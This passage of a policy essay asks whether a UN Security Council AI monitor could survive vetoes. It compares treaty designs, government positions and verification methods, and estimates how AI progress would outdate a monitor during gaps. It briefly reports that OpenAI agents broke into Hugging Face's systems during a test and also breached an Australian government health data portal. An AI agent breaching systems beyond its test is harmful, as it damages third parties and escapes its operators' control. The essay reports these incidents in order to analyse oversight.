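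A group like the MSMT, working from outside a country, could count large data centres and trace chip shipments, but it could not check a training run. An AI monitor would depend much more than the JIM or the North Korea Panel did on governments letting it in.

### An agency modelled on the IAEA

Several proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would create a new international agency. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, wants an "international AI safety agency", and the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have drafted a UN treaty that would set up an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research.

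The IAEA shows how such an agency could get its mandate without the Security Council. States approved its statute at a UN conference in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it more to inspect. The statute has no expiry date. The treaty originally ran for 25 years from 1970, but its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

If states copied this design for AI, the agency's board would judge violations by majority vote and could refer serious cases to the Council, as the IAEA's board did with Iran in September 2026. A permanent member could then veto sanctions, but it could not end the agency's mandate.

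The IAEA model has a serious gap, however, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers are the Council's five permanent members. The two leading AI developers are the United States and China, so an exact copy of the IAEA would exempt the data centres that most need monitoring. An AI agency would need far more access from both governments than either gives the IAEA.

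Robert Trager and colleagues propose using trade to put pressure on states, a plan Scholefield and colleagues also describe. An international organisation would certify states that enforced common standards, and these states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A state that refused to take part would face these restrictions without any vote in the Security Council. But the threat would be weak unless the United States, China or another very large market joined.

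### An agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. They believe that if companies built superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it would probably cause human extinction.

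The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Companies had passed the upper limit by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times that much computation. States would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so exempting smaller clusters would carry little risk.

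An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would appoint the head of a technical body, adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites and decide whether a state had broken the rules. It would act by consensus, and each member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

The treaty would have no expiry date. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The monitor would therefore continue by default, and neither government could close it by refusing a renewal.

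China could still block an inspection of a suspected Chinese site, and the United States could block a finding that an American company had broken the limits. Either could also hold up the budget or prevent the technical body from getting a new leader when its head's four-year term ended. Russia and China obstructed the restored Iran panel in a similar way, by rejecting every proposed expert.

Under MIRI's draft, disagreement between the United States and China would sometimes help the monitor. A training run between the two limits would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either could stop it. But if the technical body tightened the limits in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, so either government could end it by withholding approval.

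This could matter a great deal because the limits need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued and one government blocked every revision for three years, developers could reach the same capability with about one twenty-seventh of the computation. The draft also bans much of the research behind this trend, but that ban would work only if researchers obeyed it, and it is among the hardest parts of the agreement to check.

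But neither government could keep information from the other by blocking a decision. The technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned, and each would also gather its own intelligence. Either could act on a violation even if they never agreed on a joint finding.

The draft gives the Security Council a minor role. It allows states to use sabotage or military force against a project that threatens to create superintelligence. States should normally try steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but could skip them in an emergency. The commentary adds that the Executive Council could take its recommendations to the Security Council, as the OPCW's Executive Council can.

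Russia, France or the United Kingdom could veto the Security Council's response, but that would not end the monitoring. The United States and China would have a veto in both bodies. The draft justifies action without the Council by relying on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which it extends to pre-emptive action. Many governments and lawyers would dispute that extension, since the article refers to an armed attack. Parties would promise not to treat such action as aggression, but the promise would not bind states outside the agreement.

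### A treaty that relies on national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would leave most of the monitoring to national bodies. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set a computation threshold and audit models above it during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, states would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could audit a developer's security and management, and companies that rent out computing power would report how much their customers used.

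The mandate would come from the treaty, which would work only if both the United States and China joined. The proposal sets no expiry date and gives the Security Council no role.

It also does not settle who decides when two institutes disagree. Governments may let only their own institute examine the most sensitive parts of a model, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. American and Chinese officials would then largely judge their own countries' models. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

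Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they leave this optional. Governments would remain responsible for enforcement, so no permanent member could veto another country's audit. But a government could also choose not to pause its own leading company, and the proposal names no body that could overrule it.

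The Oxford Martin report's findings affect all these plans, though it does not propose a treaty itself. It treats the choice of institution as one of several political decisions for negotiators. It finds that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, such as a joint research project, but that verifying limits on training would depend on the inspected state's cooperation. Any state with large data centres could refuse to cooperate, with or without a Security Council veto.

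### What a veto could stop

The table compares the three designs with the options that Harack and colleagues analyse.

| Plan | Source of the mandate | Expiry date | Who judges a violation | Security Council's role | What one permanent member could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Its own statute or treaty | None, if it follows the IAEA | Its board, by majority vote | Receives referrals and can impose sanctions | Sanctions; inspections on its own territory |
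| MIRI draft | Treaty led by the United States and China | None; 12 months' notice to leave | Executive Council, by consensus | States may appeal to it | The United States or China: inspections, findings, budget and appointments. Any of the five: Security Council action |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Treaty that includes the United States and China | None stated | National AI safety institutes | None stated | A pause by its own developers |
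| Oxford Martin report | Depends on the agreement states choose | Depends on the agreement | States check one another | Depends on the agreement | Any checks that need its cooperation |

The JIM needed the Council to renew its mandate, but none of the three designs for monitoring AI would need this. Two of them, the MIRI agreement and an agency like the IAEA, could refer violations to the Council, while the conditional treaty would leave enforcement to its members.

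Unlike a treaty, the Council could still oblige every UN member to apply sanctions, including states that never joined the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry a good deal about such states, because a country outside the treaty could continue the research that its members had stopped. Under their draft, members would deny that country chips and threaten it with force. A veto would make it harder to put lawful worldwide pressure on the country, but the monitor would keep working.

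### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

The Council has discussed AI several times without creating a body to monitor it. It first met on AI's risks in 2023, when China warned against letting it become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. In 2024 Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, chaired another meeting, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

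On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. Both had called for slower AI development, as ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted the day before. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that governments would have to cooperate.

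Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every UN member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also asked for common testing standards, better evaluation and verification methods, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Someone would have to collect and check information for these measures, but not necessarily a body under the Council.

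Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, also wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems during a test earlier in the year. But he warned against decisions driven by fear and argued that open-source models help defenders.

The governments disagreed about how far international rules should go. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France called for an international framework to regulate AI, and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies.

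The United States opposed a global regulatory body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted countries to build their own expertise and use international cooperation to share best practices. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The American position allows for cooperation between national institutes, which is part of what Scholefield and colleagues propose, but not for a treaty that could make American companies pause. It is also hard to reconcile with an agency modelled on the IAEA. If a government asked the Council to create an AI monitor with powers over companies, the United States would be the permanent member most likely to veto it.

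The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. Before Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, their governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. After the meeting, the United States announced an incident channel and a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

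Scher and colleagues include a similar channel in the second of six stages that could lead to the agreement they propose and beyond it. Inspections and limits on training come in later stages, and neither government has accepted them. A channel cannot replace a monitor because it depends on each side choosing to report its own incidents.

The UN's work on AI has so far been advisory. The UN set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and in 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Council in September that the dangers were "real and imminent". UN-backed scientists also called for stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face breach, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). The General Assembly created the panel,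 so no permanent member can veto its work, but the panel assesses research and has no power to inspect a data centre.

As of early October 2026, no AI monitor has a mandate from the Security Council. News reports of the September meeting do not mention any government proposing one. A member could have circulated a draft privately, but nothing in the governments' public positions suggests that one did.

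## Do the two cases show that Council-backed AI monitoring would not last?

Russia ended two bodies that investigated for the Security Council, so it might seem that an AI monitor under the Council would go the same way. That argument rests on four premises:

1. The monitor would need the Council to renew its mandate periodically.
2. Its findings would eventually damage a permanent member or an ally of one.
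3. That member would veto the renewal.
4. The monitoring would stop when the mandate ended.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. The JIM and the North Korea Panel support some of them much better than others, and an AI monitor would watch states very different from Syria and North Korea.

### Would the monitor need renewal?

An AI monitor created by the Council would probably need regular renewals. The Charter does not require end dates, and the Council set none for UNMOVIC, its last inspection body for Iraq. But most expert bodies have mandates of about a year, and a permanent member whose own companies faced inspection would have more reason than usual to insist on an end date.

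Giving AI monitoring to existing Council bodies is less ambitious but has the same problem. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that a dedicated Council body on AI would require a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. It favors adapting what the Council already has, for instance by using expert bodies to watch for violations that involve new technology. Most such bodies are sanctions panels. An AI task given to one would expire with the panel, and might give a permanent member another reason to close it.

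The simplest objection to the argument is that a treaty body would not need the Council's renewal. This defeats the claim that AI monitoring in general would be short-lived, but not the narrower claim that monitoring dependent on the Council would be. Treaties can have end dates too. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011, was due to expire in 2026.

The Council might never create an AI monitor, let alone vote on renewing one. At the Council's September meeting, the United States rejected any "new global governance structure" to constrain AI, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). On 19 November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not allow it, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*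 reported.

China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but that is far from an offer to admit inspectors. Other governments disagree about whether the Council should be involved at all. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the careful wording of a Council statement on AI to that disagreement. Under current American policy, a veto is likely as early as the vote to create the monitor.

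### Whom would the findings concern?

The JIM first blamed the Syrian government a year after the Council created it. The Panel had worked for about 14 years before it began to trace Russia's own arms purchases. An AI monitor's work would affect permanent members' interests from the start, because it would mainly watch the United States and China, the two leading AI developers. Most sites on its first list of large data centres would probably be in those two countries.

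A monitor that only collected accident reports would face the same difficulty. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A monitor reporting both incidents would have named the same American company twice, the second time over a breach in a country allied with the United States.

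The findings would therefore almost certainly concern a permanent member, but they would not always hurt it. Syria could hardly gain from the JIM's reports, whereas an AI monitor would also confirm that declared data centres were doing what their governments claimed. Harack and colleagues call the inspected state the "Prover" because it wants to convince others that it is keeping the agreement. If the United States and China had accepted a limit on training, each would want the other to know that its own companies were observing it. Russia had no comparable benefit to gain from the JIM or the Panel.

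### Would the member use its veto?

Russia agreed to renew the North Korea Panel 14 times and vetoed its renewal only when the experts were tracing ammunition that Russia needed for a war. Vetoes have ended about three of 17 sanctions panels since 1995, so an unwelcome report is usually not enough to provoke a veto unless it threatens something the permanent member values more than the monitoring body.

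AI could easily meet that condition. Trump calls it the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Either government would resist a finding that forced it to stop a major training run, but would care much less about a finding that somebody had filed a declaration late.

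The better objection is that rivals may accept inspection so that they can monitor each other. New START is a good test because the United States and Russia ran it by consensus, so each could block any decision. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the treaty worked and how it broke down. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites until the pandemic interrupted them. Russia then refused to reschedule the visits, formally halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. President Putin's main reason was Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. Both governments said they would still observe the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to check.

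For about nine years, two rivals, each with a veto, kept an inspection system going because both wanted the information it produced. The system then failed because of a war, not because of anything the inspectors had found. A shared interest in watching each other can protect a monitor from ordinary disputes, but it did not protect this one when relations broke down severely.

Placing a monitor agreed by the United States and China under the Security Council would add a further weakness, because Russia, France and the United Kingdom could each close it too by vetoing its renewal. Russia would lose little by doing so, since it is not a leading AI developer and would lose no special view into a rival's data centres. It could also use the renewal as leverage in another dispute. The quarrel over Iran has already left the North Korea committee without a chair, and an AI monitor could likewise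 suffer from a conflict unrelated to AI.

Washington and Beijing have so far dealt with each other directly on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's account of the agreement mentions no means of checking it.

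Even their planned channel for reporting AI incidents needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protected the sensitive information in it. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. There is little sign yet that either government would accept the other's inspectors.

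A veto is therefore likely if a finding threatens a major AI project, but unlikely over a minor breach. But a permanent member that wants to stop a monitor can also reject its experts, as Russia and China did with the restored panel on Iran, or keep its inspectors out.

### Would the monitoring stop with the mandate?

Monitoring mostly continued after Russia's vetoes. The OPCW's investigation team in Syria and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on North Korea took over much of the work, though both have weaknesses.

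They could do so because the evidence had left the places they couldn't enter. Victims carried traces of sarin across a border, missiles landed in Ukraine, and ships were visible from space. A training run leaves no wreckage for others to collect. Harack and colleagues doubt that even hacking and espionage could give a rival reliable, continuing knowledge of everything a country's data centres compute.

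Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly writes in *When AI builds itself* that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs have many other uses. The company has an interest in the matter, because the difficulty of checking competitors is also its reason for not pausing alone. However, Harack and colleagues, who are more optimistic about verification as a whole, agree with Anthropic about what outsiders can see.

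People with inside knowledge can sometimes make up for missing access. Wasil and colleagues recall that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. It had gone undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work. A coalition of states could listen to such people without a mandate. But the Iranian disclosure carried so much weight partly because the IAEA could send inspectors to check it, and a coalition shut out of a data centre could not check a claim that way.

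The claim that monitoring ends with the mandate is therefore mostly false for chemical attacks and sanctions, but closer to true for AI. Without a mandate, states could still count data centres and trace chips, but they would lose the right to look inside. Even that right would be useful only while the host state respected it. In 2015 the Council ordered Syria to give the JIM full access, but it never secured that access.

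### An undeclared data centre

Suppose the Council creates an AI monitor with a one-year mandate and requires states to declare every large data centre. The monitor's annual report is due six weeks before the mandate expires. Satellite images and sales records lead the monitor's experts to a building with about 10,000 H100 chips. They can establish that the building exists and that nobody declared it, but not what the chips have computed.

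The annual timetable already looks too slow, because a forbidden training run could finish long before the report appeared. If 16 such chips take two years to reach the upper limit on training in MIRI's draft treaty, 10,000 would reach it in a little over a day.

If the building is in a state allied to a permanent member, events could closely follow those of 2017. The host would say the building is a commercial site and refuse a visit. The experts would report what they know. The permanent member would object that nobody has been inside, ask the monitor to withhold its finding until someone has, and veto the monitor's renewal if the other members refuse.

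Whether the permanent member would go that far depends largely on who uses the chips. If an ordinary business in the host country uses them, the permanent member could advise its ally to file the declaration late, whereas a chemical attack cannot be remedied that way. But companies can use chips in another country over the internet. If the permanent member's own developers had trained a forbidden model there, its government would have much the same reason to end the inquiry as Russia had in 2024.

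After a veto, other states could keep photographing the building and refuse to sell the host more chips. They would know about as much as the monitor had known, because the host had never let it in, but they would lack the standing to speak for the UN. A monitor with an open-ended mandate would continue, because it would have no expiry date and so no renewal to veto.

If the same building were in the permanent member itself, that member could veto the renewal, but it could also bar inspectors from all its data centres the next day, without waiting for the vote. Its rival, no longer able to check on it, would probably do the same, much as the United States responded to Russia over New START. The monitor could lose access to the two most important countries weeks before its mandate ended, leaving it with little to do by the time the veto closed it.

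Neither an open-ended mandate nor a snapback would solve this problem. The rival could lead a coalition and publish its satellite images, but the accused government would dismiss them as partisan, and no outsider could show what the chips had computed.

The accused government's best reason not to use its veto is that it would no longer be able to monitor its rival's data centres. That would probably persuade it to declare a commercial site that someone had overlooked, but it might not if the building housed a secret project that promised a decisive lead. Anthropic describes this temptation in its discussion of a pause in AI development, where a developer that secretly continued while the others stopped could end up ahead of all of them.

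### What a gap in reporting would cost

AI would change a great deal during a gap in monitoring, whereas a past chemical attack stays the same even as witnesses forget and samples degrade. Applying a published rate of AI progress to the gaps in reporting that followed the vetoes gives a rough estimate of how much AI would change.

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates from METR's data that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included. In February 2026, the institute's own tests of hacking tasks gave a doubling time of 4.7 months, and two later models improved faster than that trend.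 Anthropic also gives a doubling time of about four months, down from an earlier seven.

If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this to the 13 months without a report on North Korea and the 29 months without one on Syria.

| Doubling time | Growth in 13 months | Growth in 29 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (recent software trend) | 9.5 times | 152 times |
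| 4.7 months (AISI's hacking tasks, to February 2026) | 6.8 times | 72 times |
| 7 months (earlier software trend) | 3.6 times | 18 times |

Anthropic says that a model from early 2026 can do 12-hour tasks. If task length follows the trend of doubling every four months, models would be able to do tasks of nearly three working weeks after 13 months and roughly a working year after 29 months. On the slower trend of doubling every seven months, they would be able to do tasks of about one working week after 13 months and five after 29 months.

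This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether a trend fitted to less than two years of data will continue for another 29 months. AISI calls such measures "inexact predictors" of performance, and its estimates for long hacking tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Task length also doesn't measure danger. But even the slowest rate in the table would leave a returning monitor with outdated tests.

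Its limits would also be outdated. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI cites, after 29 months developers could match an old model with about one-fourteenth of the computation, so a training run well below the original limit could produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

A monitor that never closed would have a milder version of the problem. If it reported once a year and task length doubled every four months, task length would grow eightfold between reports.

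### The problem of choosing cases by their outcome

The JIM and the North Korea Panel were chosen for comparison with an AI monitor because Russian vetoes ended both, so they cannot show how often renewals are vetoed. The Council's long record of routine renewals suggests that such vetoes are rare.

The two cases are more useful when the vetoes are compared with Russia's earlier votes for renewal. Russia voted to renew the JIM in 2016 and the Panel in 2023, then vetoed the next renewal of each a year later. Each comparison involves the same body and the same permanent member, which rules out many possible explanations for the change. Before each veto, the inquiry had become more damaging to Russia, in Syria after the American air strike and in North Korea after the arms trade began. Two comparisons are a small sample, and other things also changed in those years, but they are better evidence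 of when a veto is likely than a count of closed bodies.

The count of vetoes also leaves out monitors that the Council never created because a permanent member would have blocked them, and those it weakened so that they would pass. A body that can examine only minor states, or report only to a committee that works by consensus, may survive for decades without posing a problem for any powerful state. American opposition to global regulation could likewise prevent an AI monitor from being created, or keep it weak, without a recorded veto.

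The answer also depends on how long a monitor needs to last. The JIM's mandate ran for a little over two years, and the Panel worked for nearly 15. Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that nobody should expect compliance with an international agreement to stay constant, and that an AI agreement should aim to gain time for research into controlling advanced systems, not to delay them permanently. On that view, an AI monitor that survived as long as the Panel could achieve a lot, but one that lasted only as long as the JIM would have little time to build the equipment it needed.

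### Design choices and their costs

The most direct way to remove the risk of a vetoed renewal is to base the monitor on a treaty and use the Council only for sanctions. But a treaty can take years to negotiate and binds only the states that join, whereas the Council set up the North Korea Panel within three weeks of a nuclear test. Vetoes could also still block enforcement. Wasil points out that the IAEA and the OPCW both depend heavily on the Council and the major powers to act on what they find. A treaty body can also hesitate to investigate a powerful member. Wasil notes that no official OPCW investigation followed when the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

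A monitor that exists mainly so that the United States and China can check each other should not give three other governments the power to close it. The two could start with a bilateral agreement and admit others later. But the monitor would then depend on a single relationship, which New START shows is a serious risk, and countries with no say in the rules might see little reason to follow them. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the United Kingdom would seek common standards for AI when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to ABC News. The G20 includes the United States and China and could give other countries a voice, but it has no inspectors.

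If governments nevertheless choose the Council, they should avoid an annual mandate. The Council could give the monitor an open-ended mandate, review it regularly, and require nine votes to close it. If a permanent member refused that, a five-year term would still be much better than an annual one, since the monitor would face one renewal in ten years instead of nine. The Council should also keep the renewal date well away from the date of the main report. However, a poor monitor would be harder to correct or close, and some members might refuse to create one on these terms.

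None of these rules would get an inspector into a data centre, so access needs a separate solution. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would depend less on visits. Each data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that record which data and software a computation used without revealing them. The state would later supply the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. The codes would prove that nobody had altered the data. Software that both sides had checked would then test it against the agreed rules and show each side only the result.

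A government could still disconnect its data centres, but its rival would notice quickly, without waiting for an annual report. The location of the neutral centre would matter too, because a government that left the agreement might seize a centre on its own soil. The system would be expensive, and a flaw in it could expose military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues think developers could build some of the equipment outside the chips within months, but new functions inside the chips would take several years to spread. Until then, the monitor would need human inspectors, whom a host government can expel.

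For undeclared sites, the agreement could give the accused state an alternative to closing the monitor. The state would switch off the chips at once, declare the site within a few weeks and admit inspectors, and the monitor would record a late declaration instead of a violation. A grace period without the shutdown would be far too generous, given how fast 10,000 chips could pass the limit. Even with the shutdown, a state could hide a site and declare it only if someone found it, so repeat cases would need a harsher response.

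Limits on training should tighten automatically if the parties cannot agree on new ones. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, emergency changes would lapse. Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia has used the consensus rule of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, to block updates to its lists. Automatic tightening would prevent such blocking, but it would depend on a forecast of technical progress. If the forecast overestimated progress, the rule would restrict harmless work, and the affected companies would press their governments to leave the agreement.

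Finally, the founding agreement could say what happens if the monitor closes. It could name an organisation to receive the files and set aside enough money to keep the staff for a year, which might shorten a gap of 13 or 29 months to a few weeks. But governments might then share less with the monitor, because they could not be sure who would eventually hold their secrets.
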